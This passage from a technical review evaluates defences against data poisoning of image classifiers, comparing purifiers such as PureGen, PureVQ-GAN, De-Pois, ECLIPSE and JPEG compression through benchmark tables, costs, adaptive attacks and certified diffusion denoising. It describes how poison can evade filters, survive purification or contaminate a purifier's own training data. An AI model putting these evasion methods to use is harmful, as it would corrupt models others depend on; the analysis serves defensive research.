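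*PUREVQ-GAN* attributes its accuracy to sharper images. It reports a PSNR of 35–38 dB for PureGen's output (a typical change of 3.2 to 4.5 per pixel value on a 0–255 scale), compared with over 40 dB for its own. But against gradient matching attacks, PureVQ-GAN was no more accurate than the energy-based version of PureGen. Unlike PureGen, PureVQ-GAN was also trained on the images it purified. Bhat and colleagues call training on clean versions of the purified images a "cheating" baseline, and use it only to estimate the best possible result.

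### What a learned generator adds to JPEG compression

JPEG compression requires no training and takes almost no time, yet it lowered poison success to between 0% and 1.78% in the benchmark. Bhat and colleagues chose its quality level separately for each attack, using 25 for gradient matching, 75 for Narcissus and 50 for bullseye polytope. Lower numbers mean stronger compression. But a defender who doesn't know the attack has to choose one level for all of them.

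The next table shows what happens at each level. The strong Narcissus attack changes pixel values by up to 16 steps instead of 8.

| Treatment of the images | Gradient matching: success | Narcissus: success | Accuracy in these two tests | Strong Narcissus: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 25 | 0% | 1.7% | 90% | 11.9% | 87.7% |
| JPEG, quality 50 | 0% | 1.7% | 92% | 21.7% | 89.3% |
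| JPEG, quality 75 | 2% | 1.8% | 93% | 34.1% | 90.8% |
| JPEG, quality 85 | 5% | 5.8% | 93% | 42.2% | 91.7% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 1% | 1.4% | 93% | 7.4% | 85.6% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 0% | 1.6% | 91% | 5.2% | 86.2% |

Against the two ordinary attacks, JPEG at quality 75 performed about as well as the energy-based version of PureGen and had the same clean accuracy, so the learned generator added no measurable benefit. In the benchmark table, JPEG appears to lose three more points of accuracy under gradient matching because the table reports its result at quality 25.

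The strong attack succeeded about half as often against both versions of PureGen as against the strongest compression, but both versions lowered accuracy by one and a half to two points. The diffusion version may not have to lower it that much. In the tests of different noise levels, it kept 91.0% accuracy against the same attack, which succeeded 7.1% of the time.

JPEG compression sometimes protects better than a learned generator. When Narcissus at its ordinary strength poisoned 10% of the data, which is every image in the target class, it succeeded 17% of the time against JPEG at quality 25, 52% against the energy-based version of PureGen, and 6% against the diffusion version. With both the higher strength and the higher poisoning rate, every defence failed. The attack's lowest success rate was then 54%, against the version of PureGen that alternates the two models.

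The case for a learned generator is stronger on CINIC-10 and Tiny ImageNet, which are larger than CIFAR-10. The "worst class" column gives the attack's success rate for the target class that the defence protected least.

| Defence | CINIC-10, Narcissus: success | Worst class | Accuracy | Tiny ImageNet, gradient matching: success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.1% | 90.8% | 86.3% | 26% | 65.2% |
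| EPIC | 49.5% | 91.4% | 81.9% | 18% | 60.6% |
| Friendly noise | 11.2% | 82.2% | 77.5% | 2% | 42.7% |
| JPEG compression | 18.9% | 92.1% | 81.1% | 10% | 60.0% |
| PureGen, diffusion | 4.8% | 7.7% | 79.4% | 0% | 50.5% |
| PureGen, energy-based | 7.7% | 29.5% | 82.4% | 2% | 63.3% |

An attacker who can choose the target class will choose the one that the defence protects worst. On CINIC-10, such an attacker would succeed 92% of the time against JPEG compression, about as often as with no defence, and 8% of the time against PureGen's diffusion version. On Tiny ImageNet, the diffusion version lowered accuracy by almost 15 points and the energy-based version by only 2, so neither version was best on both datasets.

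Two details weaken the comparison. To save computing time, Bhat and colleagues reused the baseline settings that had worked on CIFAR-10, so stronger compression might have done better on CINIC-10. They also trained the CINIC-10 purifier on CIFAR-10 to avoid any overlap with the classifier's data, but CINIC-10 includes images from CIFAR-10. Unless they removed those, the purifier trained on some of the images it later cleaned.

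The energy-based version had its clearest advantage over JPEG on CIFAR-100, where the defender retrained only the last layer of a pretrained network and the bullseye polytope attacker had full knowledge of that network. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 98% of the time and accuracy was 70.1%. The energy-based version lowered success to 6% and kept accuracy at 65.0%. JPEG at quality 25 lowered success to 8%, but accuracy fell to 50.4%. Even at quality 85, JPEG reached only 58.1% accuracy, and half of the attacks succeeded. One possible reason is that the earlier layers of the network had not been trained on compressed images and could not adapt to them. JPEG also reduced accuracy more than the energy-based version when a smaller network, MobileNetV2, was trained from scratch under the Narcissus attack. Accuracy was 87.9% with JPEG at quality 75, 91.8% with the energy-based version and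 93.9% with no defence.

JPEG compression is therefore a sensible first choice when the dataset is small and the perturbations are faint. A learned purifier is worth considering when the dataset has many classes, the perturbations may be stronger, or the defender is adapting a pretrained network.

### The missing accuracy figure for De-Pois

*De-Pois* reports how well the critic sorted examples into clean and poisoned, but not the accuracy of any model trained on the data left after filtering, so no comparable figure exists for this defence.

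This is a serious gap because three of its four attacks (label flipping, GAN-made poison and regression poison) aim to lower the model's general performance, so accuracy after training is the most direct measure of whether the defence worked against them. For the clean-label attack, the missing figure is how often the model still misclassifies the target image.

False alarms alone probably reduce accuracy only slightly. De-Pois discarded about 6.2% of clean images in the CIFAR-10 test. In Kua and Song's experiments, ResNet-18's error rate fell from 9.8% to 5.1% as the number of real images rose from 18,000 to 45,000. If error follows a power law between those points, losing 6.2% of the images at random would raise the error rate by about a quarter of a percentage point. That is much less than the two to four points by which PureGen lowered accuracy under gradient matching.

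But De-Pois doesn't discard images at random, and the unusual ones it tends to remove may be the hardest to replace. The estimate also leaves out the damage from the poison that remains. To measure the total effect, researchers could train the same model on the unfiltered data, the filtered data and the clean part of the data, and compare the accuracies.

### Running times

De-Pois is slow to train but fast to use. On a GTX 1060, a consumer graphics card from 2016, the first stage took 544 seconds per 500 CIFAR-10 samples and the second took 654 seconds. If these times scale with the number of samples, generating 40,000 synthetic images would take about 12 hours and training the critic on the full 50,000 about 18 hours. The real total could be lower, since a trained generator produces further images almost instantly. Both stages were much faster on the small datasets, taking 27 and 31 seconds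 per 500 points for Fourclass, and 32 and 180 seconds for house prices.

The trained critic scored 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in 0.108 seconds, so screening 40,000 would take about four seconds. It was slower than the specialised defences in every comparison (on house prices, for instance, it took 0.068 seconds and TRIM took 0.007), but differences this small hardly matter.

Bhat and colleagues timed their method on a TPU v3, a much faster data-centre chip. The table shows the median time to prepare CIFAR-10 and train one classifier.

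| Defence | Total time | Extra time compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None or JPEG compression | 3,690 s | none |
| EPIC | 3,650 s | −40 s |
| PureGen, energy-based | 4,613 s | 923 s |
| PureGen, diffusion | 7,871 s | 4,181 s |
| Friendly noise | 11,502 s | 7,812 s |

The energy-based version increases the total time by a quarter, and the diffusion version more than doubles it. The energy-based version made 150 steps and the diffusion version made 75, so each diffusion step took about nine times as long as an energy step.

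A defender who trains many classifiers on the same data has to purify that data only once. Bhat and colleagues therefore divide the purification time among 100 classifiers, which gives 9 seconds per classifier for the energy-based version and 42 for the diffusion version. Their example is less realistic, because the 100 gradient-matching experiments use 100 different poisoned datasets. A real defender wouldn't know which images the datasets shared and would have to purify each dataset in full.

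These times also exclude training the purifier, which probably takes the most computing time. The published pseudocode trains the energy-based model for 150,000 rounds, with 100 Langevin updates per image in each round's batch. The paper doesn't give the batch size, but with 32 images per batch, training would take 480 million image updates, compared with 7.5 million for purifying CIFAR-10. At the same speed, training would take about 16 hours.

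A defender can avoid this by downloading a diffusion model, though accuracy then depends on the model's training data. Against Narcissus, a public model trained on anime pictures gave 90.9% accuracy, almost the same as the 91.0% from PureGen's own model, but one trained on butterflies gave 87.8%. Poison in the purifier's training data can lower accuracy by a similar amount. When Bhat and colleagues poisoned every class in that data with strong Narcissus triggers, the diffusion version still stopped the ordinary attack, but accuracy fell from 91.5% to 88.0%. With the energy-based version, accuracy fell by only 0.6 points.

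Testing these defences takes far more computing time than using them. The main results in *PureGen* took 7,138 TPU hours, mostly because every targeted attack needs a separate training run for each trial. This may be one reason *PUREVQ-GAN* reuses the earlier figures.

### The claimed fifty-fold speed-up

*PureVQ-GAN* claims to be over 50 times faster than purifiers that work in many steps. The paper gives no timings and bases the claim on PureVQ-GAN needing one pass, while the others supposedly need hundreds of steps. PureGen uses 75 or 150 steps when a classifier trains from scratch. Step counts are also a poor measure of speed unless each step takes the same time, and a pass through PureVQ-GAN's 300 million parameters may take much longer than one step of a smaller network.

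Even if the claim is right, the total time for purification and training would fall by only 20% compared with PureGen's energy-based version, and by about half compared with its diffusion version. Purifying CIFAR-10 fifty times faster than the energy-based version would take 18 seconds instead of 923, but training the classifier would still take 3,690 seconds.

Training PureVQ-GAN could easily outweigh this saving. The purifier trains for 100 epochs, or passes through the dataset, and each epoch takes about three times as long as running the network over the same data. Training therefore takes roughly 300 times as long as purifying the dataset once, before counting the discriminator. Because PureVQ-GAN is trained on the suspect data, a defender who follows the published procedure has to repeat this for every new dataset, whereas PureGen's purifier can be reused.

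The deployment instructions would add further computing time by requiring each batch to be purified again whenever the classifier trains on it. Over the 200 epochs that Bhat and colleagues used for their classifiers, each image would go through the purifier 200 times, more than PureGen's 75 or 150 steps. Purifying the dataset once and saving the result would avoid this. The instructions also require purifying every test image, which would add computing time for as long as the classifier is in use. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so each image would first have to pass through a network 27 times as large as the classifier.

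## Attackers who know the defence

The poisons in the PureGen and PureVQ-GAN benchmark are all older than those two defences, so nobody had designed them to survive purification. Researchers publish their methods and often their code, so defenders should also expect adaptive attackers, who design their poison around the defence.

After one team proposed adversarial training as a defence against indiscriminate poisoning, others published the poisons REM and EFP to defeat it, as Wang and colleagues recount. In tests with ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, adversarial training restored accuracy to 82–86% against TAP, URP, LSP and AR, but only to 61% against REM. It also reached only 63% against SEP, which Wang and colleagues do not list among the attacks aimed at adversarial training, so factors other than knowledge of the defence also matter.

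### Degrees of knowledge

An adaptive attacker knows at least the type of defence, for example that the defender purifies images with a diffusion model. They can also learn its design and settings from the published paper, then train a similar model. If they can observe how the defence treats the data they submit, they may be able to train a copy of it. In the worst case, the attacker has the trained defence itself, which could easily happen if the defender downloaded a public diffusion model.

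Even an attacker who knows exactly how PureGen works cannot predict the random noise it will add to a particular image. De-Pois's critic and PureVQ-GAN use no random numbers after training, so anyone with a copy can compute their output for any image in advance.

### What an adaptive test has to include

Suppose D is the clean training data and P is the poison, which may be new examples or altered versions of existing ones. The most harm an attacker can do is

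damage = max over allowed P of Error(Train(Defend(D, P)))

Defend applies the filter or purifier to the combined data, Train produces a new model from the result, and Error measures how far that model falls short of what the defender wants, which for a backdoor would be the poison success rate. An ordinary benchmark evaluates the expression on a few poisons that other people designed for other purposes, whereas an adaptive test searches for a P that makes it large. The error for any one P is only a lower limit on the damage an attacker could do, so a successful attack proves that a defence is weak, but a failed one may just have been a poor attack.

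Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, carried out the whole calculation for filters that remove unusual training examples. They studied linear classifiers on tasks with two classes, such as separating spam from legitimate mail, with five filters. Each one scores the examples in a different way:

- distance from the average of the class;
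- the same distance, measured only along the line between the two class averages;
- the loss under a model trained on all the data, poison included;
- how much of the example lies outside the main directions in which the data vary;
- distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour.

The filter removed the most unusual 5% of each class, and the defender trained a model on the rest. The attacker knew the clean data, the test data and the training procedure, and could add poison equal to at most 3% of the clean data.

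With 3% poison, the error rate rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron spam dataset and from 12% to 29% on IMDB film reviews. Koh and colleagues ran each filter separately and scored each attack by its result against the filter that worked best against it. The defender also discarded more examples than the attacker had added, so even a filter that caught all the poison would have removed some clean examples.

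The attacks exploited two weaknesses. A filter that looks for isolated examples will miss a poison that has other poisons close to it, just as entering the false house record twice defeated the rule of dropping the worst-fitting point. Filters based on class averages are harder to defeat this way, but they accept any example within a set boundary, and harmful examples can lie inside it. De-Pois's threshold is also a boundary, since on CIFAR-10 it accepts anything that scores above −0.986.

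An attacker can shift the averages these filters use, because the filters calculate them from data that include the poison. De-Pois seems to avoid this problem, since its critic trains only on the trusted set and on synthetic examples derived from it. But this advantage is probably small when poison is rare. On the Enron data, an attack that treated the boundary as fixed by the clean data raised the error rate almost as much as one that accounted for the shift.

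The same study shows why a failed attack is weak evidence that a defence works. Attacks from earlier papers, which ignored the filters, had little effect. When Koh and colleagues adapted a standard method just enough to keep its poison inside the filters' boundary, the error rate on Enron never rose above 10%. A better-designed version of the same method raised it above 20%.

Results also varied between datasets. The improved attack barely affected a classifier that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s, a task for which an earlier proof had already shown that the possible damage was limited.

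Few tests of generative defences meet the same standard. The table compares the main ones.

| Test | What the attacker had | Poison designed to survive the defence? | New model trained on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues, five filters | Full knowledge | Yes | Yes |
| Anani and colleagues, De-Pois | The critic, or a copy of it | Yes | No |
| Wang and colleagues, ECLIPSE | The design of the purifier | Only for some of its steps | Yes |
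| Zhou and colleagues, DataElixir | Full knowledge | No, only the test inputs changed | Yes |

### Evading the De-Pois critic

Anani and colleagues placed a De-Pois critic in front of a separate MNIST digit classifier and tried to get altered digits past both. The defence succeeded on a digit if the critic rejected it or the classifier still recognised it, and they called the share of successes the De-Pois accuracy.

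An attacker with full access altered each digit twice, once to fool the critic and once to mislead the classifier. A more limited attacker did the same using copies of both networks, trained on the originals' outputs. For comparison, each attacker also attacked the classifier alone.

| Attack | Digits rejected by the critic | De-Pois accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Full access, classifier only | 35.2% | 35.6% |
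| Full access, critic and classifier | 20.8% | 20.8% |
| Copied networks, classifier only | 31.7% | 33.8% |
| Copied networks, critic and classifier | 21.2% | 27.1% |

The two figures in the second row are the same, so the classifier misclassified every digit that the critic let through. Targeting the critic raised the share of digits that passed it from 65% to 79%, so most of the digits that evaded the defence would have done so even if the attacker had not known about De-Pois.

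Even that 14-point gain may be an overestimate. Each alteration could change a pixel by the full permitted amount, so altering a digit twice could change some pixels by up to twice that amount. A fairer baseline would allow the attacker who ignores the critic the same total change per pixel.

The permitted change was also very large, at 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 178 steps out of 255, or 22 times the usual limit for clean-label poison, and enough to turn a black background light grey. This size matters most for the attacker with copied networks, who did better at smaller changes by ignoring the critic. The evidence that a copied critic helps therefore comes only from digits that a person would easily notice. The case against De-Pois is stronger when the attacker has full access, because a change of 0.3 then brought the accuracy below 40%, though even 0.3 is more than nine times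 the clean-label limit.

Some figures in the paper's text don't match its results table. For the attacker with copied networks, the text gives an accuracy of about 40%, but the table gives 27%. For the attacker with full access, the text gives a drop of about 70%, but the table implies 79%. Both versions support the claim that the critic can fail badly, but the exact figures are unreliable.

Whether an attacker could copy the critic depends on how the defender uses it. Anani and colleagues consider an online service that keeps learning from its users' submissions and may tell them whether it accepted their data. They add that an attacker could infer this by checking whether the poison had taken effect. In their experiment, however, they trained the copies on the networks' numerical outputs, which contain more information than a yes or no. Someone who plants images on websites for others to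 scrape would probably learn neither the outputs nor the decision.

The biggest gap in the experiment is that nobody trained a model on the digits that the critic accepted. Anani and colleagues conclude that the target model is vulnerable to poisoning again, but they designed the digits to fool an already trained classifier. Adversarial training adds such images to the training data, with their correct labels, to make a model harder to fool. However, TAP also consists of images altered to fool a classifier, and it lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 26%. Training on the accepted digits might therefore have harmed a new model, helped it or made no difference.

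The experiment shows that an attacker can evade the filter, at least on MNIST and with large changes. To show that poisoning succeeds, it would need a second stage that compares a classifier trained on the accepted digits with one trained on the same number of clean digits. Until someone runs that stage, Koh and colleagues provide better evidence that an attacker can do damage with data that a filter accepts, although they studied simpler filters and models.

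### The adaptive attack on ECLIPSE

Wang and colleagues trained new models in their test of ECLIPSE. They assumed an attacker who knows the structure of the diffusion model and the corrections applied after it, which turn some images grey and add light noise. The attacker designs faint perturbations that are easy to learn even after those corrections, so that a network learns them instead of the content of the images. The attacker uses the diffusion model's architecture, converted into a classifier, as a stand-in for the victim's model.

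The table shows the accuracy of models trained on CIFAR-10 with this poison, which Wang and colleagues call ADP.

| Defence | ResNet-18 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 24.0% |
| Greyscale | 34.4% | 41.6% |
| AVATAR (diffusion only) | 68.0% | 65.2% |
| JPEG compression | 81.0% | 78.5% |
| Adversarial training | 82.8% | 80.6% |
| ECLIPSE | 82.6% | 80.1% |

From these results, they conclude that ECLIPSE is robust to adaptive attacks. But the attacker's calculation leaves out the defence's central step, the diffusion model's noising and denoising, and includes only the greyscale and light noise that follow. Using the diffusion model's architecture as a classifier doesn't make up for this, because such a classifier doesn't remove noise.

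The results fit that explanation. Greyscale alone raised accuracy against EM, an older poison, from 18% to 88%, but against ADP only from 26% to 34%. ADP therefore largely withstood greyscale, as it was designed to, although some older high-frequency poisons do too. The diffusion model removed ADP, the supposedly adaptive poison, more easily than four poisons designed without knowledge of ECLIPSE. Diffusion alone restored accuracy to 68% against ADP, compared with 27–45% against EM, REM, LSP and SEP.

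ADP was also no more harmful overall than the eight older poisons. With ResNet-18, ECLIPSE averaged 83.8% against those poisons and reached 82.6% against ADP. An attacker who knows the defence can always use the best existing poison, so if an adaptive attack does only about as well as the average one, the attacker has gained nothing from knowing the defence. Adversarial training and JPEG compression, which ADP did not target, held up as well or nearly as well.

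A stronger test would carry the attacker's calculation through all 100 steps of noise and back. This would take a lot of memory and computing time, which may explain the omission.

### What the other purifiers have tested

Zhou and colleagues consider an attacker who knows everything about DataElixir and suspects that purification leaves faint traces of the trigger in the training images. A model might learn these traces as a weaker backdoor. To activate it, the attacker purifies triggered test images in the same way before submitting them.

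This attack succeeded in 3.1–4.5% of attempts, compared with 0.6–1.3% for the same five triggers without the extra step. Zhou and colleagues call the leftover backdoor ineffective, which is fair at these rates. It is less clear why the rates rose. Five rounds of purification remove detail, so the classifier may have misclassified more images in general, including some that landed in the attacker's class by chance. Purifying ordinary test images and counting how many are assigned to that class would show whether this explains the increase.

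The test also changes only what the attacker does after training. The poison in the training set is unchanged, so the result gives little information about a trigger designed to leave stronger traces.

Bhat and colleagues report no adaptive attack on PureGen. Their hardest tests use larger perturbations, more poison or a contaminated purifier, but all the poisons come from methods that do not account for purification. In an appendix, they acknowledge that better defences tend to lead to stronger poisons. They argue that PureGen is novel and universal enough to make this much harder, but they did not test this prediction.

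PureGen could probably have included a test against attackers who know the defence. At the speeds measured in the paper, purifying 500 poisoned images should take about 9 seconds with the energy-based version and 42 with the diffusion version. Suppose an attacker refines the poison 250 times, averages over 20 random purifications each time, and needs three times as long for each of these as plain purification takes. One set of poisons would then take about 38 hours for the energy-based version and 175 for the diffusion version. Twenty trials would take about 770 and 3,500 hours, compared with the 7,138 hours that the main experiments used. These are rough estimates, but they suggest that a well-equipped research group could run a proper test.

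*PureVQ-GAN* reports no adaptive attack either, yet claims that attackers "cannot bypass" its codebook bottleneck because a perturbation cannot precisely control which codebook entries the network selects. This may be true of an attacker who has never seen the network. But someone with a copy can observe which entries any image receives, and because the method adds no noise, the same image always receives the same ones. Rounding to codebook entries makes the effect of small changes harder to calculate, but the purifier's designers had to solve the same problem to train it. PureVQ-GAN may still be hard to attack. Without a test, though, we have no more reason to trust it against adaptive attackers than PureGen, whose random noise at least makes the outcome less predictable.

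### Evidence from purifying test images

Researchers have studied adaptive attacks on diffusion models much more closely where the model purifies test images. In that setting, the attacker alters an image so that a trained classifier still gets it wrong after purification. Early results for this defence looked good, partly because attackers had trouble calculating how a small change to the image would affect the classifier's output. The calculation runs back through dozens of denoising steps and needed more memory than was readily available, so attackers relied on shortcuts.

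Later attacks reduced this problem. *DiffAttack* (2023) does the calculation in segments to save memory, and is designed to disrupt the image at intermediate stages of purification as well as at the end. It outperformed earlier adaptive attacks by a wide margin. Its tests suggest that a moderate amount of noise protects best.

*ADBM* (2024) found that even the improved evaluations of DiffPure, Nie and colleagues' method, were insufficient. Its evaluation calculates the effect of a change to the image through the entire purification process and averages over many random purifications. The researchers ran it three times on 512 CIFAR-10 test images and checked that more effort did not make the attack more successful. This check would be a sensible requirement for tests of poisoning defences too. In one comparison of two ways of running the denoising process with 100 or 10 steps, accuracy was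 85–94% on clean images and 41–46% under attack.

These results don't show that an attacker can poison a model through PureGen, because poisoning training data is a different problem from altering test images. An attacker who alters a test image can work out how a fixed classifier will respond, whereas a poisoner has to predict what a future classifier will learn from thousands of purified images, most of them clean. The poisoner also gets only one attempt, since the defender purifies the dataset once, while someone attacking a deployed classifier may be able to submit images repeatedly.

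In other respects the poisoner has an easier task, partly because PureGen does not purify test inputs. A backdoor can also draw on hundreds of training images with the same trigger, whereas an altered test image has to fool the classifier on its own. Suppose purification leaves a tenth of an 8-step perturbation, a shift of about 0.17 in its original direction, and also moves each image randomly by about 0.13 in that direction. In a single image, the remaining shift is hard to distinguish from chance. Averaging over 500 images shrinks the random part to 0.13/√500 ≈ 0.006, which makes the shift obvious. A purifier can therefore hide a trigger in each image without removing it from the dataset. However, classifiers don't average images like this, and existing attacks seem to fail even when purification leaves much of the perturbation in place.

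The test-time studies show that carefully chosen changes can pass through a diffusion model and still alter a classifier's answer. The failure of ordinary poisons against PureGen therefore doesn't show that purification blocks every harmful perturbation. Defences for test images also looked much stronger before anyone attacked them thoroughly, and nobody has yet done so for PureGen or PureVQ-GAN.

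### Poison in the generative model's own training data

An attacker may also target the generative model. Bhat and colleagues tested this by training purifiers on images that carried Narcissus triggers for all ten classes at once. They then used these purifiers to defend a classifier against Narcissus on CIFAR-10. The table shows the average poison success rate for ordinary (8-step) and strong (16-step) triggers.

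| Triggers in the purifier's training data | Ordinary attack: diffusion | Ordinary attack: energy-based | Strong attack: diffusion | Strong attack: energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 1.6% | 4.6% | 8.7% |
| Ordinary | 1.7% | 1.6% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Strong | 1.6% | 1.3% | 2.9% | 17.7% |

The diffusion version protected the classifier as well as before in every case. But when its training data contained strong triggers, the classifier's clean accuracy under the strong attack fell from 90.3% to 83.7%. An attacker who only wanted to lower clean accuracy would therefore have had some success.

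The energy-based version failed in one case, when both the purifier's data and the classifier's data contained strong triggers. Average poison success doubled to 17.7%, and for the worst class it rose from 23% to 44%. This was probably because the model had learned to assign the triggers low energy, as it does normal data, so its steps no longer removed them. The size of the increase is uncertain because success varied widely between classes.

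Bhat and colleagues consider it unlikely that an attacker could reach the training data of both the classifier and the purifier. That assumption is reasonable for PureGen, whose purifier can train on separate images that the defender chooses. It does not apply to PureVQ-GAN, which trains its purifier on the suspect data, so an attacker who poisons the classifier's training set also poisons the purifier's.

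*PUREVQ-GAN* relies on the poison being rare. If 99% of the images are clean, the discriminator should learn what clean images look like and push the reconstructions towards them. In the paper's benchmark, three existing attacks succeeded at most 1.64% of the time against a purifier trained on data with 1% poison. But the paper doesn't compare this purifier with one trained on clean data, so we can't tell how much the poison weakened the defence.

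The reconstruction loss also works against the defence, because it rewards the network for reproducing every image accurately, including any trigger. When 1% of CIFAR-10 is poisoned and all the poison is in one class, a tenth of that class carries the trigger, so the trigger is not rare within the class. The argument fails completely for indiscriminate poison, which the paper does not test, because such poison can alter every training image and leave no clean majority to learn from.

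Visible triggers can defeat a defence whose diffusion model was trained on poisoned images. BadNets did this to DataElixir when Zhou and colleagues trained its diffusion model on images with the patch. DataElixir changed the labels of 85% of the poisoned images, which would normally count as a good detection rate. But about 730 of the roughly 5,000 kept the attacker's label, and those were enough for the backdoor to work almost every time. With a clean diffusion model, only about 30 kept it.

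The patch survives and faint triggers do not, probably because the added noise doesn't hide the patch. The difference may also come from the test design, since Bhat and colleagues used a different trigger for each class, while every poisoned image in the BadNets test had the same patch.

The contaminated diffusion model restored the BadNets patch in images that already had it, but it could also have spread the poison by adding the patch to other images. Zhou and colleagues checked for this by purifying datasets that contained other triggers and then testing the resulting classifiers with the BadNets patch. The patch attack succeeded in only 0.5–0.7% of attempts, no more than ordinary errors would produce.

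Zhou and colleagues suggest that defenders without a trustworthy source train the diffusion model on data from many untrusted sources. This works as long as those data do not contain the trigger that the attacker used on the suspect dataset. If only one source contains the trigger, mixing it with others reduces the damage. Mixing helps less against an attacker who spreads the trigger widely across the web, since the defender may then collect it in both the suspect dataset and the diffusion model's training data.

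Spreading is a greater risk for De-Pois, whose generator can copy a trigger from the trusted set into the synthetic examples. The poison also does not have to be a visible pattern. *Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* describes an attack that changes how often features occur together in a generator's output while leaving each feature as common as before. For example, suppose half of a set of generated faces smile and half wear glasses. If the two features were unrelated, a quarter of the faces would have both. An attack could raise this to 40% without changing how many faces smile or how many wear glasses. Each face would still look normal, but a critic trained on the faces would learn the false association as a property of clean data.

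## Guarantees against every attack within a stated bound

A certificate covers all attacks up to a stated size, whatever the attacker knows, so it does not depend on which attacks researchers have tried. Wang and colleagues support ECLIPSE with a theorem about every possible poison, but the theorem is not a certificate because it does not state a maximum attack size.

### What ECLIPSE's theorem proves

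The theorem concerns the first half of purification, in which the defender adds Gaussian noise to the images. Let p be the distribution of poisoned images and q the distribution of clean ones, both after noise has built up for a time t. Then

d/dt KL(p ‖ q) = −(g²/2) · F(p ‖ q) ≤ 0

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they become easier to tell apart. The number g sets how fast the noise builds up. F is the Fisher divergence, the average squared difference between the slopes of log p and log q. F cannot be negative, so the KL divergence between the poisoned and clean image distributions never increases as noise is added. Nie and colleagues had already proved the same inequality for test images.

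Wang and colleagues correctly conclude that enough noise will mask any poison of bounded size, but enough noise will also mask everything else in the data. Their proof does not use the bound on the poison. It requires only that the distributions be smooth and fall off quickly, so it applies equally to the difference between pictures of frogs and pictures of ships.

Suppose some feature of frog pictures follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Poison shifts the feature by 0.5, and ships differ from frogs by 4. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s and averages d apart, adding noise of variance v gives

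KL = d² / (2(s² + v))

| Variance of the noise | KL, poisoned and clean frogs | KL, frogs and ships | Lowest possible error in telling frogs from ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 8 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.025 | 1.6 | 19% |
| 99 | 0.00125 | 0.08 | 42% |

Both divergences shrink by the same factor, so the noise erases the differences between classes as fast as it erases the poison. The denoising network receives only the noisy image, so it can sharpen it but cannot recover its original class. In the ECLIPSE experiments, increasing the noise from 100 to 150 steps lowered accuracy against seven of the eight poisons.

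Purification works better when the poison shifts images in a direction where clean images hardly vary. If clean images have a standard deviation of 0.1 in that direction and the poison shifts them by 0.1, adding noise of variance 0.09 cuts the divergence between clean and poisoned images from 0.5 to 0.05. The same noise lowers the divergence between images of frogs and ships only from 8 to 7.3. The theorem applies to both cases and does not distinguish between them.

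It also gives no minimum speed at which noise closes the gap. In the first example, the gap closes 25 times more slowly once the noise variance has reached 4 than it did at the start. Like the proof by Nie and colleagues, this result gives no upper limit on the gap that remains at the noise level the defender uses. Even a small remainder may matter if thousands of training images share it.

Nor does the theorem cover flipped labels, because p and q describe images without their labels.

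### Certified diffusion denoising

A certificate needs a limit on how much the attacker can change the whole noisy training set, and a way to turn that limit into a statement about predictions. Randomised smoothing provides both. Cohen and colleagues developed it in 2019 for altered test images. The defender classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2023) added a diffusion model that cleans each noisy copy before classification. They certified 71% accuracy on ImageNet against any change to an image of Euclidean length up to 0.5.

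To protect against poisoning, the defender adds the noise to the training set instead. Rosenfeld (2020), in *Generalizing randomized smoothing for pointwise-certified defenses to data poisoning attacks*, describes this idea, starting with random changes to labels. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, apply it to images:

1. Choose a noise level σ and find the diffusion step t at which (1 − aₜ)/aₜ = σ², where aₜ is the quantity that sets the mix of image and noise.
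2. Add fresh noise at that level to every training image, and remove it with a ready-made diffusion model.
3. Train a classifier on the result.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, for example 1,000 times, and let the classifiers vote on the test image.
5. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence limit P on the probability that a classifier trained this way chooses the winning class. If P is above one half, the certified radius is σ · Φ⁻¹(P). Otherwise, abstain.

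Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. If σ = 0.25 and P = 0.9, the radius is 0.25 × 1.28 = 0.32. If changes to the training images have a total length below 0.32, they cannot alter the outcome of the vote, apart from the small chance that the confidence limit is wrong.

The certificate guarantees that the prediction is the same as it would be without the poison, but that prediction can still be wrong. Certified accuracy is therefore the share of test images that the vote both classifies correctly and certifies. The guarantee assumes that the attacker does not change the labels or the test image, so it does not cover backdoor attacks. The first version of the paper claimed protection against changes measured in any norm, but a 2025 revision, retitled *Certified Robustness to Clean-Label Poisoning Using Diffusion Denoising*, specifies the Euclidean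 norm.

The proof does not depend on the diffusion model, which denoises the images so that they are usable for training. A better denoiser could therefore raise accuracy without weakening the guarantee. But the denoiser must not depend on the suspect data, because otherwise the attacker can change the procedure as well as its input.

Hong and colleagues seem to overlook this condition in one of their extensions. To recover some accuracy, they train the classifier for a few epochs on the original, possibly poisoned images, then on the denoised ones. They claim the guarantee still holds, but this does not follow from the smoothing proof, because the poison now reaches the classifier without any noise. Starting from a network trained on a separate dataset avoids the problem.

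### How much change the certificate covers

The certified radius limits the combined change to all training images, so it is much smaller than it first appears. Even if 10,000 classifiers all agreed, P would be 0.9993 at a confidence level of 99.9%, and the radius would be 3.2σ, or 0.80 for σ = 0.25. The next table converts this radius into the uniform change it allows at every pixel value, on the 0–255 scale.

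| Images the attacker alters | Largest certified change at σ = 0.25 | At σ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 steps | 14.7 steps |
| 500 | 0.16 steps | 0.66 steps |

A common clean-label attack alters 500 images by up to 8 steps, for a combined length of up to 38.9. This is almost 50 times the largest radius at σ = 0.25. A total change of length r produces a divergence of r²/(2σ²) over the whole training set, which is up to about 12,000 for this attack, while the certificate allows about 5.

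These figures favour the defence. In the pseudocode, σ is on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, which makes every attack twice as long as on the 0–1 scale used here. Hong and colleagues also define the attack's size as the sum of the lengths for the separate images, which is larger still. Their appendix converts a limit of 16 steps into a length of 3.48, but only for a single image.

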